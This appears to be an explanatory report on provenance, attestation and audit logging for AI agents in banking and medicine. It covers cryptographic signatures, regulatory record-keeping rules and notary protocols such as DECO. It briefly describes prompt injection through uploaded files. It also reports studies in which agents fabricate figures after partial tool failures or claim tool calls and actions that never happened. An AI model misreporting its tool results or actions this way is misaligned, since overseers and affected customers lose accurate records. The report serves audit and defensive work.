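# Verifying where an AI agent's inputs, tool results and actions came from: provenance and attestation for audits in regulated settings

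## What an auditor of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps, call other programs and take actions on someone's behalf. When a regulated firm such as a bank or a hospital uses an agent, its regulator must be able to find out afterwards what the agent read, what data other systems returned to it, and what it did. Two groups of techniques serve this purpose, provenance and attestation. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. Attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made by an identifiable person, firm or device. The public knows provenance mostly from deepfakes, where people want to know whether a picture is genuine. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) argues that agents also raise the question of what a system did and under whose authority.

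In June 2026 the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The Canadian bank TD (2026) describes agents that sort a borrower's documents, extract the key figures, calculate income, check it against some of the bank's policy requirements, check consent, look for discrepancies and write a summary for a human underwriter. TD says this takes under three minutes, down from an average of 15 hours. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that this is the bank's first AI agent and that it also gathers missing documents.

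### A refused loan

Suppose a bank lets its AI agent decide small loans on its own. A customer applies for $20,000 over five years and uploads a payslip. The agent looks the customer up at a credit bureau, checks their wages with a payroll-data service, and reads the payslip and the bank's lending policy. It then refuses the loan and sends the customer a refusal letter. Six months later, an inspector from the bank's regulator asks what happened.

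An auditor has to know how an agent runs. A language model only writes text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, reads that text. When the text contains a request to use a tool (any program, database or outside service that the agent can call), the harness makes the call and adds the tool's response to what the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop in symbols. The model reads the user's request *q* and the standing instructions *s*, picks an available tool *τ* and writes a call *c*. The tool returns a payload *z* = *τ*(*c*), and the model writes its reply *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. In the lending case, the standing instructions come from the bank, which is the operator, the firm that deploys the agent and is legally responsible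 for it.

| Step | What the model writes | What comes back | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to open the application and the payslip | $20,000 over five years; gross pay of $5,200 a month | Input |
| 2 | A call to the credit bureau | Existing debt payments of $1,400 a month | Tool response |
| 3 | A call to the payroll-data service | Gross pay of $3,900 a month | Tool response |
| 4 | A call to open the lending policy | Refuse if debt payments would exceed 40% of gross pay | Input |
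| 5 | A call to enter a refusal in the loan system | Confirmation | Action |
| 6 | A call to send the letter | Confirmation | Action |

Payments on the new loan would be about $450 a month, bringing the customer's total monthly payments to $1,850. That is 47% of the income reported by the payroll service and 36% of the income on the payslip. The customer qualifies for the loan only on the payslip figure, so the inspector needs to see both figures and know which one the agent used.

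*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires, in general terms, that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. An audit log is a dated record of such events, kept so that others can examine it later.

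### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the techniques for making a log checkable rest on three pieces of cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from any piece of data. One common formula, SHA-256, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 64 characters that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the start of the string to ef537f25. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second document with the same hash. An inspector who has the payslip's hash from the day of the application can therefore check whether the payslip in the file has changed since. But if the hash is kept in the same file, whoever alters the payslip can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

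A digital signature closes this gap. Suppose the payroll service has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It signs its response, "gross pay $3,900", with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone at the bank changes the 3 to a 5, the check fails, and the bank cannot make a valid signature for the altered response because it does not have the secret key.

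The inspector still needs to know whose public key it is. An impostor can generate a key pair in a second and publish the public key under the payroll company's name. A certificate is a statement that a given key belongs to a given organisation, signed by a party the inspector already trusts. A web browser relies on one each time it opens a bank's website.

A certificate is itself a small attestation, and attestations vary in strength. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a working draft for the body that sets internet standards. It places an agent's signature on its own account of its actions at the weak end and evidence from the device about what software was running at the strong end.

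### Five questions about one record

Take the payroll service's response as it sits in the bank's file. The inspector has five separate things to find out about it.

A response is authentic if it came from the payroll service, and it has integrity if it hasn't changed since it arrived. A valid signature under a certified key is good evidence of both, which is probably why people tend to confuse them. But a response can have integrity without being authentic. If the bank hashes a forged response, the hash can prove that nobody has changed the forgery since.

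Completeness means that nothing is missing from the record. Suppose the payroll service split its answer over two pages and the harness fetched only the first, so a second job paying $1,300 a month never reached the model. The first page's hash is correct and its signature is valid, but the file omits the job that would have reversed the decision. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite measurements from a firm that checked its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. The firm had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only in part, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the reading tool's limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the recorder left out and why. Whole entries can also be missing.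 If the agent queried the payroll service twice and got two different numbers, a log with only one of the calls will show no sign of the discrepancy.

Authority is whether the agent was allowed to do what it did, such as whether the customer had agreed to the credit check and whether the bank had given this agent the power to refuse a loan of this size without a human. An agent has no legal standing, so its authority has to trace back to a person or organisation through a series of grants. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the governing rule that each grant may narrow the permissions but never widen them. The paper also cites a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, the credit bureau can record that a request came from the bank but not which agent sent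 it.

The last question is whether the content is true. Suppose the customer's cousin owns the repair shop that issued the payslip and, as a favour, wrote in $5,200 when the customer earns $3,900. The false payslip still passes on authenticity, integrity, completeness and authority, because it came from the shop, nobody has altered it, the bank holds the whole page, and the customer agreed to let the bank read it.

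This is a familiar kind of mortgage fraud. Freddie Mac, one of the two big US buyers of home loans, describes a case in *True Lies* in which an employer confirmed a borrower's job when the lender checked. The employer later told Freddie Mac's investigator that the borrower had worked there for a month and had left several weeks before the check. The borrower was still working for a supposedly former employer, on much lower pay, and a signature on the paystub would not have revealed this. The investigator worked by visiting workplaces, interviewing employers and borrowers separately, and comparing their stories with the file.

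Auditors of company accounts already work with some of these distinctions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence for listed companies, requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces. For electronic data the company received from outside, the auditor must understand the source and test either whether the company modified the data or its controls over the data. When two sources disagree, as with the $5,200 and $3,900 figures, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter. Both figures may be authentic, so that work has to go beyond checking signatures.

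### Who might falsify or omit something

The applicant is the most obvious source of false documents, and can alter a payslip or invent an employer. Fannie Mae's *Misrepresentation of Borrower Employment Scheme* (2018), an alert from a major buyer of US home loans, lists ten Northern California businesses that appeared as employers on loan applications and seemed not to exist. If an agent reads the application, the applicant can also hide instructions in an uploaded file, hoping the model will follow them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

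A tool provider may send data that is authentic but wrong, and signing the data would not reveal the error. In January 2025 the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, ordered the credit bureau Equifax to pay $15 million, in part because coding errors had led it to send lenders inaccurate credit scores for several hundred thousand consumers. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* attributes the inaccurate scores to "test code" that the company had put into a live scoring server.

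An agent can misreport what its tools returned. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a tool set to fail. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong answer as fact. The way the tool failed mattered most. Agents mostly reported that they could not get the data when the tool refused access, but 38% of runs ended in fabrication when it returned part of the data with no error message. For example, after a cut-off read returned half the rows, one agent gave total revenue as $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

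Sethi and colleagues tested a model under an operator-style prompt and found that it never misreported a failure when the tool returned an error. But when the tool reported success and returned the word "redacted" in place of the value, the model misled the user in 45% of cases, either by presenting a value the tool had not supplied or by giving a false reason for withholding one.

The two studies seem to disagree about cut-off data, since Sethi and colleagues found only 3.5% misreporting there. The likely reason is that the responses in their study stopped before the value the user wanted, so the gap was noticeable, while the half-table in the study by Kaynar and colleagues looked complete. The half-table is the worrying case for the lending agent, because a table cut off after the first of two jobs looks the same as a complete table with one job.

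The models in both studies are small or noticeably weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for newer systems. Simple remedies can also help. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, misreporting fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, the strongest agent that Kaynar and colleagues tested fabricated in 5.5% of all faulted runs and in 27% of those with partial data.

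Sometimes no tool call takes place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong-answer runs of proprietary models in which the model never received a tool response. In 462 of them, the model wrote the tool call and the final answer in the same output, and the harness took the answer and stopped before making the call. The harness is partly at fault, and the same models may do better under another one. Agents can also claim actions that do not appear in the trace, which is an error category in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software. So when the lending agent's closing summary includes "payroll service confirmed $3,900; letter sent", the inspector has evidence only of what the model wrote. To establish what the payroll service returned and whether the letter was sent, the inspector needs records from another part of the system.

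The operator has the most to lose from an inspection. *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), a notice from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, describes a close parallel that involved no AI. Staff at the audit firm KPMG created meeting minutes and working papers for the regulator's inspectors and passed them off as documents from the time of the audits. A tribunal set the fine at £20 million and cut it to £14.4 million, partly because KPMG had itself reported the misconduct to the regulator. A bank with a badly reasoned refusal in its files could falsify log entries in the same way, without having to write them itself. It could rerun the agent until it produced a better-looking trace, then file that trace under the original date.

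Whoever keeps the log, whether a department of the bank or an outside company, can drop entries, backdate them or show different versions to different readers. An intruder with stolen credentials can act in the agent's name and, with enough access to the bank's systems, delete the traces.

### What an ordinary log leaves open

Suppose the bank gives the inspector a detailed log. The bank chose the capture points, the places in its system where an event first becomes a record. Its administrators can edit the database, and its staff ran the query that produced the inspector's extract. A legal duty to keep logs does not change any of this. The inspector also cannot avoid relying on the log by running the agent again. Otsuka and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a second run that approves the loan does not prove that the record of the first is false.

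Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have tampered with it undetected. The agent's own account gets 0. An ordinary log gets 1, because the agent cannot rewrite it but the operator can. Signed records in a log that an outsider witnesses get 2, because any later change is detectable. Records produced by attested software get 3, because an entry invented before it reaches the log is also detectable. In their worked example, a firm audits its purchasing agent with an internal audit team, a second AI agent and ordinary logs, yet the operator can still rewrite the list of exceptions undetected. They deduce this from who holds which powers and do not measure how often operators cheat, but the deduction is enough for an inspector, who cannot tell an honest log from a carefully rewritten one.

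Kühlewind and Birkholz propose dividing the recording among the parties. The user's side records the request and any approvals, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records the calls it received, with a shared identifier linking the records. They concede that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude. Otherwise, it gives the inspector another source to check. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else. By that ranking, the payroll service's own record of having sent $3,900 is stronger evidence than the bank's copy. But the payroll service's records can't show what the agent did with the number or whether it ever opened the payslip, and only the bank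 has records of that part of the run.

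## What current rules require firms to record

How much of the run the bank has to record depends on the country and the line of business. For a US consumer loan, the main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must keep the application, and any other written or recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the customer the outcome. So when the inspector arrives after six months, the bank should still have the payslip and the figures from the credit bureau and the payroll service. But Regulation B lets the bank keep copies, and doesn't require it to show that its copy of the payroll figure matches what the payroll service sent.

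Most record-keeping rules have the same gap. The table compares Regulation B with EU rules and other US rules. The EU rules are Article 12 of the AI Act, the Act's two articles on keeping the resulting logs, and DORA, which covers the computer systems of financial firms. The US rules are Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for firms that trade securities; Rule 4511 of FINRA, the industry body that supervises those firms; HIPAA, the law on patient data; and Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations, on electronic records.

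| Rule | What the firm must record | How long | Protection against alteration | Proof of source | Outside custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Loan applications and the information used to evaluate them | 25 months | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Events in the operation of high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months | Not in the logging articles | No | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Listed business records, including communications | 3 or 6 years for most records | Unalterable storage or an audit trail | No | No, but outside storage firms must promise the SEC access |
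| FINRA Rule 4511 | Records that FINRA's rules require | 6 years where no other period applies | As in Rule 17a-4 | No | As in Rule 17a-4 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems that hold patient data | No period stated for logs | For patient data, not specifically for logs | No | No |
| FDA Part 11 | Entries, changes and deletions in electronic records | As long as the record itself | Secure audit trail | Checks on the source of data, where appropriate | No |
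| DORA | Events in the firm's computer systems | The firm sets the period | Yes | No | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that judge whether a person is creditworthy, so a lending agent at an EU bank would be high-risk. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: detecting that the system has become a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the firm that uses it monitor its operation.

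Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a watchlist. For those systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for lending agents and does not mention tool calls or tool responses, so whether the bank must log the $3,900 figure from the payroll service depends on whether it is relevant to one of the three purposes. It probably is, since a wrong income figure is an obvious way for a lending system to harm someone, but the firm that designs the log makes that judgement first.

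Article 12 does not require cryptographic logs, although companies that sell logging software often tell customers that it does. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures, protection against tampering, proof of where data came from, or who should hold the log. Article 12 allows the bank to keep its log in an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit.

The vendors could make a somewhat better case from other provisions. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical rules under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, require financial firms to protect their logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. A bank might choose cryptography to meet these duties, but neither Article 15 nor DORA prescribes cryptographic logs. Access controls that keep intruders out would still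 allow the bank to rewrite its own log.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The provider develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which corresponds to the operator in this report, uses it. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The refusal in the example is six months old when the inspector arrives, so a firm that kept its logs only for the minimum period could be deleting them that week.

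None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as lending agents and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that firms needed to show compliance were not ready.

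Cooley also describes an exemption for older systems. A firm that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the changed system must meet all the duties. Operators of AI agents often replace the underlying model or add tools, so they will probably face disputes over which changes are significant. A bank that launched its lending agent in 2027 and never changed it might never have to meet Article 12.

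### The logging standards

European technical standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The two relevant logging standards are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI systems generally, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft written to support Article 12.

Neither yet gives firms that presumption. DIN, the German standards body, dates the international standard to 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, and lists the European version as a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, sent out the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin for lending agents.

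VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German electrical engineering association, summarises a draft of the international standard. Under the draft, systems should log routine operation, automated safety and performance checks, and interventions by people. When something goes wrong, the log should include the error code, the operation that failed, any retries, and what the system did instead. These records would help an inspector investigate a payroll service that refused access, but they would help less with data that was cut off without warning, as in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, because the system would have no error to log.

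The draft that VDE describes does not prescribe a fixed format for logs, and it lets each firm's governance scheme determine who can read, write or delete them. A bank could therefore let its own staff delete entries and still comply. Outsiders can have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

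The European draft from CEN would help auditors by defining an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. If the bank's procedure required a payroll check and the agent skipped it, the missing check could be an event to log. The draft also says that when the possible harm is irreversible, the firm must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and work out what caused it, which for some systems would mean far longer than six months.

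Its definition of traceability is narrower than an inspector of the refused loan would want. The logs must let an authority verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If someone forged the payroll response, the approved version of the agent would still have read an income figure, applied the lending policy and refused the loan, as intended. The log could therefore meet this definition even though the income figure in it was false.

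The draft also has a clause on log protection. If that clause stays in the final text and the EU cites the standard, it will bind firms that rely on the standard to show that they comply with Article 12, but not firms that choose another way to show it.

### Brokerage firms in the United States

The US rules that deal most directly with altered records in finance apply to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. If an affiliate of the bank were a brokerage that used an agent to place trades, the rules would cover its records, though not the bank's loan. Rule 17a-4 used to require firms that kept these records electronically to store them only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

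Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms can either stay with WORM or use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion (FINRA, 2022). The trail must also identify who made a change, if a person made it, and allow the firm to recreate the original record. According to the SEC's guide to the amendments, firms no longer have to notify their supervisor before using an electronic system.

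Both options protect a record only once it is stored. If staff stored a falsified trace, WORM storage would preserve it unchanged. The audit-trail option is also weaker because the firm's own administrators run the system that is supposed to record their changes.

Under Rule 17a-4, if another company stores a broker-dealer's records, that company must file an undertaking with the SEC to hand them over on request. This comes close to an outside check, because the SEC could get the records without going through the firm. In its 2025 letter *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main US trade association, asks the SEC to repeal this requirement. SIFMA argues that cloud companies build their services so that they cannot read customers' records, and that some therefore refuse to sign the undertaking. It adds that the SEC can already compel firms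 to produce documents and has rarely, if ever, used the undertaking.

The argument about cloud companies is fairly strong. A storage company that cannot decrypt a file can hand over only an unreadable copy. Even a readable copy would contain only what the broker-dealer chose to upload. The undertaking would help if a firm refused to cooperate or destroyed its own copies, but it would not reveal that a firm had falsified a record before storing it.

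Broker-dealers must keep communications for three years, and keep them easily accessible for the first two, while investment advisers must keep theirs for five. SIFMA wants three years for both. Under FINRA Rule 4511, firms must keep records required by FINRA's rules for six years if no other period applies, and must store them as Rule 17a-4 prescribes.

FINRA has also published guidance on AI agents, but no new rules for them. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms might store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which version of a model they used and when. It warns that long chains of reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain. It also tells firms to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but gives no method. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes the types of agent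 that firms were beginning to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and execute trades. Both documents state that they create no new legal requirements.

FINRA's latest annual report, published on 7 December 2026, goes somewhat further. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs for their agents, restrict the agents' access to other systems, and decide clearly who can shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. These too are suggestions, so ignoring them would not by itself break a record-keeping rule.

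Supervisors in Canada and Singapore have concentrated on records about models. Under Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, will expect institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI, and to document them throughout their use. The guideline will apply to TD and its mortgage agent. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that include a similar inventory of AI uses. An inspector could use an inventory to find out which version of the lending agent the bank had approved, but it would not contain what the agent read on the day it refused the loan.

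### Medicine and drug manufacture

Under the audit-control requirement of HIPAA's Security Rule, US hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them must have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. The rule does not list the events to record, and HIPAA's six-year retention period for policies and other compliance documents does not expressly cover logs. If an AI agent opened a patient's chart, the hospital would need some way of recording activity in the chart system, but the rule does not specify that the record must include what the system returned to the agent or how the agent used it.

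Part 11 goes further by requiring a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records when an operator created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the firm must keep the trail for as long as the record. The rule applies to electronic records that the FDA's other rules require, including many from drug factories and clinical trials.

Part 11 is also the only rule in the table that directly addresses the source of data. It requires device checks, where appropriate, to determine whether a data input or an instruction comes from a valid source. In a factory, this might mean confirming that a weight came from the correct scale. The same principle could apply to an agent's tool calls, requiring a firm to confirm that a test result came from the laboratory's system. But the words "where appropriate" give the firm considerable discretion over when to check.

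Drug inspectors judge records by five principles, abbreviated ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Suppose an agent in a vaccine factory queries a refrigerator's sensor and writes "storage temperature confirmed at 5°C" in the production record. That sentence is the model's account of the reading. The inspector would want to see the original record, which is the sensor's response with the sensor's identity and the time. If the agent filled in a missing reading an hour later based on earlier ones, the entry would fail several of the principles even if the number were plausible.

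The European Commission's draft annex on AI in drug manufacture, published for consultation in July 2025, is stricter about the technology itself. It covers models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would keep generative AI, including large language models, out of critical manufacturing uses. For less critical uses, a qualified person would have to be responsible for checking that the output was suitable. A manufacturer could not use a language-model agent to decide whether a batch of medicine was safe to release, even with better logs.

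### When an agent's working counts as a record

Most of these duties apply only to things that count as records or events. The lending agent's run produced instructions, tool calls, tool responses, notes the model wrote between calls, and a letter. Regulation B requires the bank to keep the payroll service's response because the bank used it to evaluate the application. It is less clear whether the bank must keep a second payroll response that the agent fetched and ignored, or a note in which the model considered approving the loan.

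Broker-dealers have long argued about which communications they must keep, because Rule 17a-4 covers those relating to their "business as such" and firms are unsure how far that phrase reaches. By August 2026 neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specifically for AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panellists thought existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

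How recordkeeping rules apply to AI depends on how it is used, according to *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a podcast with three lawyers from the firm Reed Smith and a guest from Smarsh, which sells archiving software. If a firm uses AI within a compliance process, the output may be evidence that the process took place, and therefore a record. If an employee uses AI to write a draft, then edits it and saves it elsewhere, the AI's version may not be a record. A chatbot's exchanges with the public count as communications. Craparo points out that firms must keep communications even when they are not final, but generally keep only the finished version of other kinds of record. A firm would therefore keep an agent's intermediate steps if they were treated as communications, but would generally discard them if they were treated as drafts of another kind of record.

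Many financial firms are accepting more risk than usual because their lawyers do not want to obstruct the use of AI. Diana and colleagues describe firms that leave conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the ordinary office system and extend the retention period, instead of moving them to a write-once (WORM) archive. An inspector could read these conversations later, but if the SEC decided that they were records, the firm would have kept them without the protection against alteration that Rule 17a-4 requires.

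SIFMA wants the SEC to exclude all AI tool inputs and outputs from the rules on keeping communications. Its members have reason to worry about a broad definition. By SIFMA's count, the SEC brought more than 90 cases over business messages that firms had failed to preserve, with penalties of more than $2.2 billion, and gave no credit for good-faith efforts to comply. SIFMA argues that AI inputs and outputs are not communications between people and that firms do not exchange them with customers. It adds that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could choose to keep more than the minimum.

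The argument is strong for an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo but weak for an agent that writes to customers. The refusal letter in the lending example is both an AI tool's output and a message to a customer, and a brokerage's agent could send similar messages about trades. Tool responses are harder to classify. A price that a data service sends to a trading agent is not a communication between people, but it may be the reason for the trade. If the firm can decide whether to keep the price, it also decides whether an inspector will ever see it. Some of the companies arguing for broad retention sell the archives, so they have a commercial interest in it.

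The SEC may soon narrow its record-keeping rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had scheduled two proposals on record-keeping for October. One would clarify or remove the "business as such" test for broker-dealers. The law firm Proskauer thinks the other would probably clarify which communications investment advisers must keep. The SEC labelled both proposals "deregulatory", and Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* takes this as a sign that the agency intends to reduce what firms must keep. Neither proposal would change the rules until the SEC adopted it as a final rule. But if the SEC accepted SIFMA's proposed exclusion, the rules on communications would no longer require a brokerage to keep its AI agents' prompts and outputs, even though FINRA advises firms to log the agents' activity in detail.

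## Proving where a tool's response came from

When the lending agent looked up the customer's debts, the credit bureau's reply travelled over TLS, the encryption used for "https" web addresses. During the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection, the bureau's server presented its certificate and signed part of the exchange. The harness checked both, so the bank has good reason to believe that the $1,400 figure came from the bureau. But six months later the bank can't prove this to the inspector, even if it saved every byte of the connection.

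But the bureau signs only the handshake, during which the two sides also agree on shared secret session keys. The sender of each later message uses a session key to compute a short tag, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. Because both sides hold the keys, nobody can tell whether the bureau or the bank made a given tag. If the bank wants the refusal to look right even on the payslip's income of $5,200, it can change the debt payments in its saved copy from $1,400 to $1,700, which brings the total to 41% of income, and compute a valid tag for the altered reply. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by TLSNotary, an open-source project that works on this problem, compares a TLS session that someone ran alone to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited.

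There are four main remedies.

| Remedy | Who must cooperate | What the inspector must trust | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source signs its response | The source | The source's key and certificate | A stolen key, or a signature that covers too little |
| An outside party joins the connection | The bank and the outside party | That the two did not collude | Collusion, a stolen key or, in one variant, a hijacked network |
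| Protected hardware fetches the data | The bank and whoever makes or runs the hardware | The hardware, its maker's keys and the program inside | Physical attacks and faulty programs |
| The file carries a signed history | The maker of the software or device that created the file | That software or device | Extracted keys, tricked devices and deleted histories |

### Signatures from the source

The most direct remedy is for the bureau to sign its response with a key that the bank doesn't have. The internet's standards body published a general method for this, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), in February 2024. The server adds one field to its response that lists the parts of the message the signature covers, and another that holds the signature. The signature can cover a hash of the body, the time of signing, and parts of the original request.

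A signature protects only what the signer chooses to cover. If the bureau signs only the body, and the body doesn't name the customer, the bank could file the reply under someone else's application. Covering the request as well prevents this. The bank also has to keep the response exactly as it arrived. If its harness keeps only the figures, the inspector can't recompute the hash. The bank should keep the bureau's certificate too, since the bureau may have changed its key by the time anyone checks.

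A signed credential works in a similar way, but the customer delivers it. The payroll service gives the worker a signed statement of income, the worker stores it on a phone, and the bank checks the signature when the worker presents it. The payroll service doesn't have to be online then. However, a credential from January still has a valid signature in March, when the worker may have lost the job. The bank could therefore rely on outdated information unless the service set an early expiry date or the bank checks whether the service has withdrawn the credential.

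Both methods need the source to do something new. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins cryptography and AI, notes that websites would have to upgrade to support TLS-N, a proposal to build signing into TLS itself. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that a source that controls the signing can also decide which data people may take elsewhere with proof attached. That matters a lot to a person who wants to prove something against a website's wishes, but probably less to a bank, which pays the bureau and can ask for signatures in the contract.

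Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to an agent and exchanging calls and responses. MCP supports OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting software permission to use a service. This helps determine whether a tool should answer a call, but it doesn't show anyone else what the answer was. Otsuka and colleagues note that identity is outside MCP's scope by design. The official registry of MCP tools covers their descriptions and how to find them, and leaves further security checks to others, according to *Cartograph* (2026), a paper on tool discovery. In the November 2025 version of MCP, a tool response has places for content, an error flag and free-form extra data, but no standard place for the source's signature. A provider could put one in the extra data, but an ordinary harness wouldn't be set up to check it.

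The program that answers an MCP call is often a small adapter that the bank runs, which then queries the bureau. If the adapter signed the response, the inspector would have only the bank's signature, which would not prove that the data came from the bureau.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools and signs a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the output, the time, and whether the call ran and succeeded. Its interface can't sign text that the model wrote, so a missing receipt would expose an agent that falsely claimed to have called a payroll service. But the program derives its signing keys from one master secret, so a bank that held the secret could forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

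*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four AI vendors it examined also sign the tool calls their models write. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the vendor detect tampering with a conversation, but *Beyond Training* does not count them as provenance that a third party can verify. They also cover the model's request to the bureau, not the bureau's response, which is what the inspector wants to see.

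### A witness in the connection

If the bureau won't sign, the bank can still get evidence by letting an outside party, usually called a notary, take part in the connection while it is open. The idea dates from April 2013, when Dan Smidt posted it on a Bitcoin forum. DECO (Zhang et al., 2019) shows the mechanism most clearly.

In an ordinary handshake, the server picks a secret number *s* and sends *sG*, where *G* is a publicly known point on a mathematical curve. Nobody can feasibly work back from *sG* to *s*. The client does the same with its own secret number. Each side then combines its secret number with what it received, which gives both the same shared secret, and they derive the session keys from it.

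In DECO the bank and the notary together play the client:

1. The bank picks a secret number *b* and the notary picks *n*. The bank sends the server the sum *bG* + *nG*. The server computes the shared secret *Z* = *s*(*bG* + *nG*) as it would for any client, and notices nothing unusual.
2. The bank can compute only *b*(*sG*) and the notary only *n*(*sG*). These add up to *Z*, but neither party knows the total. They use two-party computation, a technique for calculating with secrets that neither side shows the other, to turn their halves into shares of the key that makes the tags.
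3. They jointly compute the tag for the bank's request, and the bank sends it.
4. The bureau's encrypted reply arrives. The bank gives the notary a copy, which fixes the reply before the bank is able to forge one.
5. The notary releases its share of the key. The bank can now check the bureau's tag and prove to the notary what the reply contained.

The order of the last two steps matters because by the time the bank has the whole key and could make a false tag, it can no longer swap the reply.

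The bank can reveal one line to the notary and hide the rest, such as its password for the bureau's service. But a line can mislead out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who sends the bank's help desk a message containing the text of a $5,000 balance, views the message in the same session, and then reveals only those words as if they came from the account page. Similarly, the bank could reveal a joint applicant's debts from a credit report as if they belonged to the other applicant. DECO counters this by making the prover show where the line sits in the reply's structure.

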